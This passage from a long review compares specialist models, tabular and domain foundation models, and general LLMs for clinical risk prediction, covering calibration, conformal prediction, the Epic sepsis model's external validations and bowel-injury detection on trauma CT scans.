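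TabICLv2 did much worse, and Ebrahim traced most of the problem to one default setting. The model divides its log-odds by a "temperature" of 0.9 before converting them to a probability, which pushes every prediction away from 50%. For example, a 3% risk has log-odds of −3.48, and dividing by 0.9 gives −3.86, a risk of 2.1%. In the scenarios with a 3% event rate and 3,000 patients, TabICLv2's average prediction was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points too low. In the scenarios with a 10% event rate, resetting the temperature to 1.0 raised the share of adequately calibrated samples from 8–13% to 62–71%. Measuring only AUROC would not have revealed the problem.

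Pretraining also did not prevent miscalibration when the event rate differed between the development data and the new population. In a sepsis dataset where the rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, every model's risk estimates were far too low. Refitting the probabilities on 500 local patients cut the average error from 12–14 percentage points to about 3. With 100 local patients, the correction reduced the error less, and in the simulations it usually made calibration worse.

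### Simulating a patient's future

Comet, a domain foundation model from the American health records company Epic, estimates the risk of an event by generating possible futures for a patient and counting how many contain it. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues pretrained Comet on the records of 118 million patients (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025).

Comet first turns each record into a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 7,105. A hospital visit begins with a token for its type, followed by tokens for the department and the patient's complaint. A diagnosis code becomes one to three tokens, ordered from the general category to the detail. A laboratory result becomes one token for the test and another for the value's decile in the usual distribution. Further tokens mark the time between events, from a few minutes to six months. The input excludes notes, images and vital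 signs.

During pretraining the model learns to predict the next token. To estimate a risk, it starts from the patient's history and draws one token after another until it has covered, say, the next two years, and then starts again from the same history. If $k$ of $n$ simulations contain the event, the estimated risk and its standard error are:

$$\hat p=\frac{k}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

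If an event occurs in 7 of 100 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 7% with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so another 100 simulations could easily give 4% or 10%. Running more simulations reduces the standard error, which measures only the random variation between draws. If the simulated futures are systematically too healthy, an estimate from 10,000 of them will still be too low, even though its standard error is small.

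Some simulations reach their length limit before the two years are up. Comet's general formula drops these unless the event has already happened. If 20 of the 100 simulations stopped early without the event, the estimate would be 7 out of 80, or 8.8%. The bias is probably largest for very sick patients, whose records grow fastest.

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks without fine-tuning. The table compares the AUROC of the largest version (1 billion parameters) with that of the best specialist model for each task.

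| Task | Largest Comet model against the best specialist |
|---|---|
| Complications of type 2 diabetes | ahead on most |
| Complications of high blood pressure | level or ahead on 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease and stroke in patients treated for high cholesterol | behind on all |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | ahead on 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of a new disease within two years | ahead on 1 of 6 |
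| Readmission within 30 days | ahead, 0.770 to 0.717 |

Ties may partly explain Comet's weak result on new diagnoses, as they may for GPT-4o's low scores at NYU. Fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each disease, and Comet ran only 60 simulations per patient. A patient with a true risk of 1% has a 55% chance of getting an estimate of zero, and one with a true risk of 3% has a 16% chance. Ties at the bottom of the ranking barely affect the area under the precision-recall curve, on which Comet beat the specialists for all six diseases. Comet's scores rose with the number of simulations and began to level off at about 64.

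The specialists had plenty of labels, up to 5 million patient histories per task, but poor inputs. XGBoost, the main comparator, received only a count of how often each token appeared. Comet uses the same ten tokens for the level of a laboratory result across all 1,000 tests, so the counts show how many results were unusually high but not whether they were for glucose or sodium, or how recent they were. A hospital building its own specialist would supply the actual values. Waxler and colleagues also trained a task-specific transformer on the full sequences for some of the tasks, but XGBoost generally beat it. The results support the claim that one pretrained model can replace dozens of quickly built specialists, which is useful to a hospital that would never build them, but they don't show that it beats a carefully built specialist.

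Comet was well calibrated when predicting how many visits a patient would make in the next year. The researchers published no calibration curves for disease risks and did not check calibration within groups of patients. They also drew the test patients from the same years as the training patients, so the test did not measure how well the model performs as medical practice changes.

### Pretraining on codes or on words

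Med-BERT and CLMBR are older domain foundation models, also pretrained on millions of coded patient histories, but they supply inputs to a classifier instead of simulating a patient's future history. *Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data* compared them with fine-tuned LLMs, including Mistral and several versions of Llama, at predicting heart failure in patients with diabetes and at predicting pancreatic cancer.

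On cohorts of more than 30,000 patients, the two domain models had higher AUROC, but by less than one point. On a smaller pancreatic-cancer cohort, with 199 cases among 3,810 patients, Llama 3.1 70B and Med-BERT had similar AUROC (86.1% and 85.3%). Med-BERT had a much larger area under the precision-recall curve (55.9% versus 41.1%), so the patients it ranked highest were much more likely to have cancer than those Llama ranked highest. This difference matters more than the similar AUROC if a hospital can scan only a few dozen people.

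A third approach did best. It used LLMs without fine-tuning to turn each history into a list of numbers, then fitted a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to those numbers. This raised AUROC above 90% and the precision-recall figure to as high as 66%. The LLM only provides a description of the patient, which the classifier, trained on local outcomes, turns into a probability.

Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, help explain why a model trained on text can predict outcomes well from structured patient records. They replaced each code in MIMIC-IV with its description in words, trained Mistral-7B further on the resulting histories and then fine-tuned it on each outcome. Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.932, against 0.915 for a fine-tuned version of CLMBR and 0.868 for XGBoost. When they repeated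 the procedure with bare codes instead of words, its AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772, so the model evidently draws on what it learned about the words.

The lead over the competitors is less certain, because about a fifth of the events in MIMIC-IV had no equivalent in CLMBR's vocabulary and XGBoost again received only counts of codes. The knowledge was also of little use without local training. Mistral-7B scored 0.627 zero-shot for death in hospital. Fine-tuning it to predict that single outcome raised the score to 0.932, but also turned a general model into a specialist.

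### Asking a language model for the risk

Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, so its zero-shot score says little about larger ones. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, tested 15 LLMs, among them GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on seven outcomes in intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The LLMs received each patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs, vital signs and laboratory results written out as a narrative. Six conventional models learned from 6,600 labelled patients. These are the best AUROCs on either side for five of the outcomes in MIMIC-III:

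| Outcome | Best conventional model | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.909 (XGBoost) | 0.870 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 0.855 (logistic regression) | 0.712 (Gemini 2 Pro) |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.823 (random forest) | 0.689 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 0.734 (support vector machine) | 0.646 (Gemini 2 Flash) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 (logistic regression) | 0.523 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

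Wang and colleagues left the conventional models at their default settings, so tuning them would probably have widened the gaps. The LLMs came closest to the conventional models when predicting death, as with the notes at NYU.

On readmission, 13 of the 15 LLMs scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the outcome definition includes the 27% of patients who died in hospital and so could never be readmitted. A model relying on general medical knowledge may treat severe illness as a sign of readmission and rank many of these patients near the top, whereas a model trained on the labels can learn that the sickest patients often aren't readmitted.

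*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025) found that LLMs without fine-tuning performed worse than locally trained models, though they improved with each release. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results. It tested how well an LLM could predict which patients sent home from an emergency department would return within nine days and be admitted, as just over 1% did. The LLM summarised each visit from the notes and structured data, then estimated the risk.

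At Weill Cornell in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.703 without examples and 0.746 with three example patients of each kind in the prompt, slightly above CatBoost's 0.723. At Vanderbilt in Nashville, GPT-5 mini scored 0.789 and a plain logistic regression 0.799. The researchers attribute the different results to Vanderbilt's structured data, which seem to capture more of the relevant information and leave less for an LLM to add from the notes. That may be right, but the two hospitals also used different LLMs, and the Vanderbilt sample contained only 106 returns, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between the two models in either direction.

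A comparison of individual errors at Weill Cornell gives the most useful evidence on whether failures can be predicted. Of 231 patients who returned, Gemini and CatBoost both caught 134 and both missed 29. Gemini alone caught 30, and CatBoost alone caught 38. The models therefore fail on partly different patients, so a disagreement between them is a reason to review the case again. Gemini's severity ratings were a poor guide, since it had given low-acuity ratings to about two-thirds of the 38 patients that only CatBoost caught. About 24% of its summaries also contained at least one clinical fact that the record did not support.

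For each visit, Gemini used about 17,600 tokens and took 1.4 seconds when given three examples of each kind, while CatBoost took about a millisecond.

### Training a language model on outcomes

None of these LLMs had any training that rewarded accurate probabilities. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, supplied some. They used notes from MIMIC-III rather than tables, but the method would apply to either. From 702 hospital admissions they built 6,900 questions, such as whether a patient would need dialysis before discharge, with the answers taken from later notes. They then trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to state a probability $p$, and rewarded it with the log score. With $y=1$ if the event happened and $y=0$ if not, the reward is:

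$$r=y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average reward by stating the true probability. Suppose that among patients with a certain kind of record, a fraction $q$ have the event. The average reward for answering $p$, and its slope, are:

$$\bar r(p)=q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p),\qquad \frac{d\bar r}{dp}=\frac{q}{p}-\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

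The slope is zero only at $p=q$. If 20% of such patients need dialysis, an answer of 20% scores −0.50 on average, compared with −0.69 for 50% and −0.64 for 5%. A reward for correct yes-or-no answers would instead be highest if the model answered "no" for every one of these patients, and it would be the same whether the model estimated the risk at 2% or 40%.

The training worked. The table gives the results on 500 held-out questions, a quarter of which had the answer yes.

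| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 24.8% for every question | 0.200 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.795 |

Before training, the model ranked cases moderately well, but its Brier score was no better than that of a constant guess because poor calibration offset the benefit of its ranking. After training, its calibration error was about as low as this test could measure. With 500 questions in ten equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of roughly 0.04 by chance. The model's tiny lead over GPT-5 is therefore too small to distinguish from chance.

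GPT-5's result is more surprising because it matched the trained model without any training on these questions. A general model's stated probabilities can evidently be good on average. The study did not include a specialist model. Its questions also mix many kinds of event, so it doesn't show whether either model is calibrated for dialysis or death separately.

### When the prompt moves the risk

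A later OpenAI model gave much poorer probabilities on a single, well-defined outcome. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to predict death in hospital after a brain haemorrhage. The model received 18 variables recorded on admission to intensive care, such as pupil size and level of consciousness. The researchers tried four prompts on the same 435 patients, of whom 86 died, and compared the answers with those of an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same three hospitals. The table shows the results if doctors flag every patient with a predicted risk of at least 50%, with counts calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

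| Method | AUROC | Deaths flagged (of 86) | Survivors flagged (of 349) | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 50 | 17 | 75% |
| GPT-5.3, plain prompt | 0.874 | 83 | 154 | 35% |
| GPT-5.3, with examples | 0.861 | 85 | 216 | 28% |
| GPT-5.3, reasoning in steps | 0.868 | 77 | 122 | 39% |
| GPT-5.3, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 77 | 115 | 40% |

The prompt hardly affects AUROC but greatly affects the number of false alarms. The worst prompt flagged almost twice as many survivors as the best. The examples in the prompt were all patients who had died, which may have pushed the estimates up. Kuo and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation may come from differences between runs rather than between prompts.

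The study did not include a formal calibration analysis, but the last column shows that calibration was poor. At least half of the patients given a risk of 50% or more should have died, but under every prompt fewer than half did. The cut-offs that best separated deaths from survivors were between 0.74 and 0.88 for GPT-5.3, compared with 0.16 for XGBoost. A hospital using GPT-5.3 could set its alarm at 0.8 and get reasonable results, but it would be using the number as a score, not as a risk, and would have to find a new cut-off whenever someone edited the prompt or the vendor updated the model. XGBoost also needs a sensible cut-off, since at 0.5 it missed 36 of the 86 deaths.

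### What conformal prediction adds

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, a hospital can try to measure its uncertainty separately. Conformal prediction does this by replacing a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to GPT-4o's predictions, again from notes, of whether intensive-care patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital.

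For each patient in a group whose outcomes are known, the analyst records how far the model's probability for the true outcome fell short of 1. The analyst then finds the value that 90% of these shortfalls do not exceed. For a new patient, the set includes every outcome with a shortfall below that value. It may contain "dies", "survives" or both, and "both" means that the model's probabilities do not separate the two outcomes at the chosen level of error. The method works with any model and does not require calibrated probabilities, but new patients must resemble the earlier ones.

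On its own, GPT-4o was a poor predictor. It predicted death for 93% of the patients who died but also for 87% of those who survived. The conformal sets contained the true outcome for 90.4% of patients, as guaranteed. But coverage was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for survivors, because the guarantee applies to patients overall and not to each group.

That average also came from a sample with equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Only 19.3% of the full cohort died, and with that mix the same two rates would give a coverage of about 85%, short of the target. Setting a separate cut-off for each outcome would fix this but produce more sets that contain both answers. GPT-4o favoured "survives" for only 13% of survivors, yet the sets included it for 81%, so roughly two-thirds of survivors must already have received both answers. Before the outcome is known, conformal prediction can stop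 a doctor from mistaking a weak model's confident "yes" for evidence, but it can't make the model informative.

### When only a few patients have labels

The ranking reverses when very few labelled patients are available. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) put the records of 10 to 50 labelled patients in the prompts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained conventional models, TabPFN and a second tabular foundation model on the same patients. The tasks were to predict death from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes, and the subtype of an acute leukaemia. All three datasets were released after the LLMs' training cutoffs, so the LLMs can't have memorised them.

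With 10 training patients, both LLMs ranked new cases significantly better than every other method on all three tasks, and about as well as the other methods did with 50. The LLMs' results also varied much less with the choice of training patients. Their advantage had largely disappeared by 50 patients. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, trained methods caught up with newer language models at a similar point, about 64 rows.

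Bigan and Dufour then removed the context by replacing "creatinine" and the other column names with codes, standardising the values and relabelling the outcomes 0 and 1. The LLMs' performance fell to that of the conventional models. Their advantage had come from prior knowledge of variables such as creatinine, not from a better ability to find patterns in ten rows of numbers.

Even here the LLMs' raw probabilities were unusable as risks, because nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1. After recalibration on the same few patients, their average Brier score matched that of the best conventional models, but the calibration curves varied widely between sets of training patients. A dependable correction takes more data. Ebrahim's correction used about 500 labelled local patients, which is well over the number a specialist model needs to catch up with the LLMs.

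## The Epic sepsis model, a narrow tool in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Epic, the company that built Comet, supplies hospitals with a specialist model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis.

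The Epic sepsis model is narrow in its training data and its use, and hundreds of hospitals run it, so it is a good test of the assumption that narrow models are reliable. None of the validation studies compares it with a general model, so they can't show which kind predicts sepsis better.

### How a score becomes an alert

The model converts a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and diagnoses into a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Higher scores mean a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers a warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two Houston emergency departments where a warning appeared when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6.

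*Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana, added a check by nurses. The alert shows the nurse the patient's abnormal values and three questions: whether the symptoms suggest an infection, whether the patient has at least two of the listed signs, and whether an organ is failing for a reason other than chronic disease. If all three answers are yes, the nurse can order a lactate test, check vital signs more often and start a timer that the whole team can see. If any answer is no, the alert is silenced for 24 hours.

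Over six months in 2022, staff began 1,959 of these screenings. They answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients, 182 of whom were already receiving appropriate treatment. Only 39 screenings, about one in 50, led staff to start the sepsis protocol.

### Version 1 outside its training data

Epic released version 1 of the model, a penalised logistic regression, in 2018. Epic fitted the weight of each input to data from three health organisations, and the weights were the same at every hospital that used the model.

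Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations there and found an AUROC of 0.63. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged nearly one patient in five and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

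Version 1's AUROC has ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The range reflects differences in method as well as differences between hospitals. The study that found 0.83 identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, while the one that found 0.47 counted only predictions made before doctors began to act.

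Differences in patients between hospitals affect how well the model works. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a University of Michigan summary of a nine-hospital comparison, reports that version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis is probably harder to distinguish from other illnesses in sicker patients. In Houston, the model caught only 14.7% of cases within six hours of an alert, and half of its alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset. Ostermayer and colleagues attribute this partly to the racial mix of their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black, but they give no accuracy figures by race to support this.

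The definition of sepsis also changed between development and testing. Epic trained version 1 on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It also set the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, the model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

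A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics. Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because the doctor had already acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They used the highest score from each hospitalisation and varied only the time after which they excluded scores.

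| Predictions counted | AUROC | Cases caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Version 1 could therefore look accurate while adding little to what doctors already suspected.

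The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has other causes too. Less information is available early in a stay, and a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The 0.47 may also understate the model's performance. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, which gave many of them far more chances to record a high score.

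Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this problem from ordinary data leakage, in which information from the future gets into the inputs. An order for blood cultures is already in the record when the model runs, so checking timestamps doesn't reveal the problem. Deleting orders from the inputs doesn't fully solve it, because a worried nurse may also measure blood pressure more often. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and staff activity performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

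### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched on its retrained model. For each site, they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

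| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis (PPV) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
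| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 clearly outperformed version 1, which ran in the background on the same visits and reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 also depends less on doctors' suspicion of sepsis. Its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

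One hospital can't copy another's threshold, because a score of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a score of 37 at Emory. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

Leaving out some cases makes the results look better than they are. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the share of cases caught drops from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to between 48% and 54% elsewhere. No model could have given much warning of these cases, but a hospital that relies on the 60% figure will overestimate how many of its sepsis cases the alert catches.

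Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins in hospital. A silent test at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, in which staff could not see the scores, supports this. The test, reported in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), ran a retrained version 2 on 198,494 visits. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the model's AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

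The overall AUROC also depends on the mix of visits. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore comes from separating people who are well enough to go home from those who are not, which staff already do.

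### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A patient who stays for three days receives 288 scores, so analysts have to decide what counts as one prediction. Tuttle and colleagues tested two definitions on the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, using version 2 of the model without local training.

The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 there were six false alerts for every true one. The prediction-level analysis used each patient's highest score over the previous two hours, checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and repeated this every hour. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

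The patient-level figure overstates the model's performance because the analyst uses the outcome to choose which scores to count. If the model raises a false alarm two days before a patient develops sepsis, the analysis leaves that alarm out. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm for them.

But prediction-level scoring can be too strict. Suppose a patient's score stays above the threshold for the 48 hours before sepsis begins. If a correct prediction has to come within four hours of onset, 176 of the 192 high scores count as false alarms. In the four-system study, there were 24 to 69 high scores for each correct one with a four-hour limit, but only 4 to 8 when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. The whole-stay figure suits a hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list, while the figures for short limits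 better reflect what a nurse faces if every high score triggers an alert.

The 0.62 is also lower than other prediction-level results for version 2, which were 0.75 to 0.85 in the four health systems and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Local training probably explains part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the clustering of both high scores and sepsis in the first few hours did not raise the figure.

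Hospitals often mute repeat alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because an early false alarm can mute a later correct one. The drop somewhat overstates the harm, since staff have already had one warning about every patient whose alerts are muted. Muting reduces interruptions, but in the four-system study most of the remaining alerts were still false.

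### Changing the definition of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues compared the same patients' scores against three official definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, which was used to train version 2, requires signs of organ damage together with a suspected infection. Researchers infer that suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Hospitals use SEP-1 to report quality to Medicare, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a public-health definition that requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

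| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The same model's AUROC was 0.94 or 0.85 depending on the definition of sepsis, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. SEP-1 gave the best AUROC, but alerts were more often right under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more patients as having sepsis. Calibration was poor under all three definitions, with an error of 0.05 to 0.07, which is larger than the average risk.

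The definition also affects how early a warning seems. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Mass General Brigham's most balanced threshold, the median warning came 3.4 hours before that onset. But clinicians may act later with real patients than when reading a case description. In the four health systems, version 2's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order.

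### What a local test would have caught

A silent test on a hospital's own patients would have revealed version 1's low AUROC at Michigan before any nurse saw an alert. Such a test would also show which threshold to use, how many patients lack an early blood count, and how many alerts to expect. At Mass General Brigham, a silent test showed that a threshold of 9 would catch 82% of sepsis cases but flag 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

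A hospital testing the model on its own patients can detect that the model relies on doctors' suspicion of sepsis only by excluding every prediction made after the first culture order. When those predictions are included, version 1's AUROC in Michigan's data is as high as 0.87. Testing at a second hospital doesn't remove the need for this exclusion, because doctors there also order cultures when they suspect sepsis.

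COVID-19 changed the model's alerts in ways that no test in 2019 could have predicted. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the study did not measure how many alerts were correct. But a daily count of alerts, which doesn't require knowing which patients had sepsis, was enough to show that something had changed.

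A silent test also can't show whether alerts help patients. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence of better outcomes. Dutta and colleagues discuss one such study, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. They consider it prone to bias because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

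Sepsis cases that staff don't recognise are the hardest to study, because under Sepsis-3 a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics. If the model correctly flags a patient whom staff never treat, the alert counts as a false alarm.

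## Diagnosis from medical images

Researchers can compare specialist and general models more easily on medical images than on sepsis alerts, because hospitals have released large sets of labelled scans.

### Bowel injuries on trauma scans

Between 2% and 5% of patients with blunt abdominal trauma have an injured bowel, and a late diagnosis makes death more likely. The signs on a CT scan range from free air in the abdomen to a slight haziness around the bowel. In *Beyond Calibration*, Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five models on an international collection of scans from 23 hospitals.

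Two of the five models were domain foundation models, both pretrained mostly on chest images. MedCLIP was trained on 217,000 medical images paired with text. The researchers used it zero-shot, comparing each scan with five written prompts and raising an alarm if at least four matched. RadDINO converts each slice of a scan into a list of numbers, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression to these numbers. The other three were specialist models: a convolutional network (CNN), a transformer, and Team Oxygen's ensemble, which had won a public competition on this dataset. The specialist models and RadDINO's regression were trained on labelled data from 3,147 patients, only 71 of whom had a bowel injury.

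The test set had 100 patients, 42 with a bowel injury. The other 58 had an injured liver, spleen or kidney. Raythatha and colleagues also ran the models on 50 patients with nothing wrong in the abdomen. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for AUROC.

| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity, another organ injured | Specificity, normal abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadDINO | 0.68 (0.57–0.79) | 78.6% | 50.0% | 100% |
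| MedCLIP | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 90.5% | 32.8% | 84% |
| CNN | 0.64 (0.53–0.74) | 73.8% | 55.2% | 96% |
| Team Oxygen | 0.64 (0.53–0.75) | 40.5% | 87.9% | 100% |
| Transformer | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 42.9% | 75.9% | 100% |

MedCLIP and Team Oxygen have the same AUROC, but MedCLIP detected more of the 42 bowel injuries (38 versus 17) and raised more false alarms (39 versus seven).

A hundred scans are enough to show that these two error patterns differ. The interval for sensitivity is 80% to 98% for MedCLIP and 26% to 55% for Team Oxygen, and the intervals for specificity are just as far apart. But the test can't show which model ranks patients best. Raythatha and colleagues call the two groups' AUROCs "equivalent", but the data are also consistent with a true difference of 0.1 in either direction, and the transformer may be no better than guessing. Halving the width of the intervals would take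 about four times as many patients, including about 170 with bowel injuries, which is more than twice as many bowel injury patients as in the whole training set.

### Why other injuries cause false alarms

Raythatha and colleagues tested whether foundation models raise false alarms because of organ confusion, their term for detecting that something in the abdomen is abnormal but not which organ is damaged. For example, fluid in the abdomen can come from a torn liver or a torn bowel. Researchers often attribute false alarms to prevalence instead, because a model that has not learned how rare a condition is will flag it too often.

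Their test compares the last two columns of the table. Neither group of patients has any bowel injuries, so a difference in prevalence can't explain why a model with a fixed threshold does worse on one group. Specificity was lower when another organ was injured, by 51 percentage points for MedCLIP and 50 for RadDINO. The 50 normal scans came from the training data, which probably inflates specificity on those scans for the models trained on that data. MedCLIP wasn't trained on it, so its drop is the clearest evidence of organ confusion.

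Like other recalibration, correcting for prevalence keeps patients in the same order, so it amounts to moving the threshold. If a torn liver and a torn bowel get the same score, a stricter threshold removes both alarms or neither. At an AUROC of 0.64, a strict threshold would give roughly Team Oxygen's results, which were few false alarms but 25 missed injuries.

The same reasoning weakens another of the paper's conclusions. Specificity fell by only 12 points for Team Oxygen, 24 for the transformer and 41 for the CNN, which Raythatha and colleagues take as a sign that training on labelled scans reduces organ confusion. But a stricter threshold would also make the drop smaller. Sensitivity and specificity on the test set add up to about 129% for each of RadDINO, the CNN and Team Oxygen, as one would expect from similar models with different thresholds. Because every patient in the test set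 without a bowel injury had another injured organ, AUROC here measures how well a model distinguishes bowel injuries from injuries to other organs, and the specialists had no clear lead on it. In the competition, the eight winning entries averaged an AUROC of 0.85 for injuries to the bowel and its supporting tissue, so this mix of patients is probably harder for specialists too.

### Which error costs more

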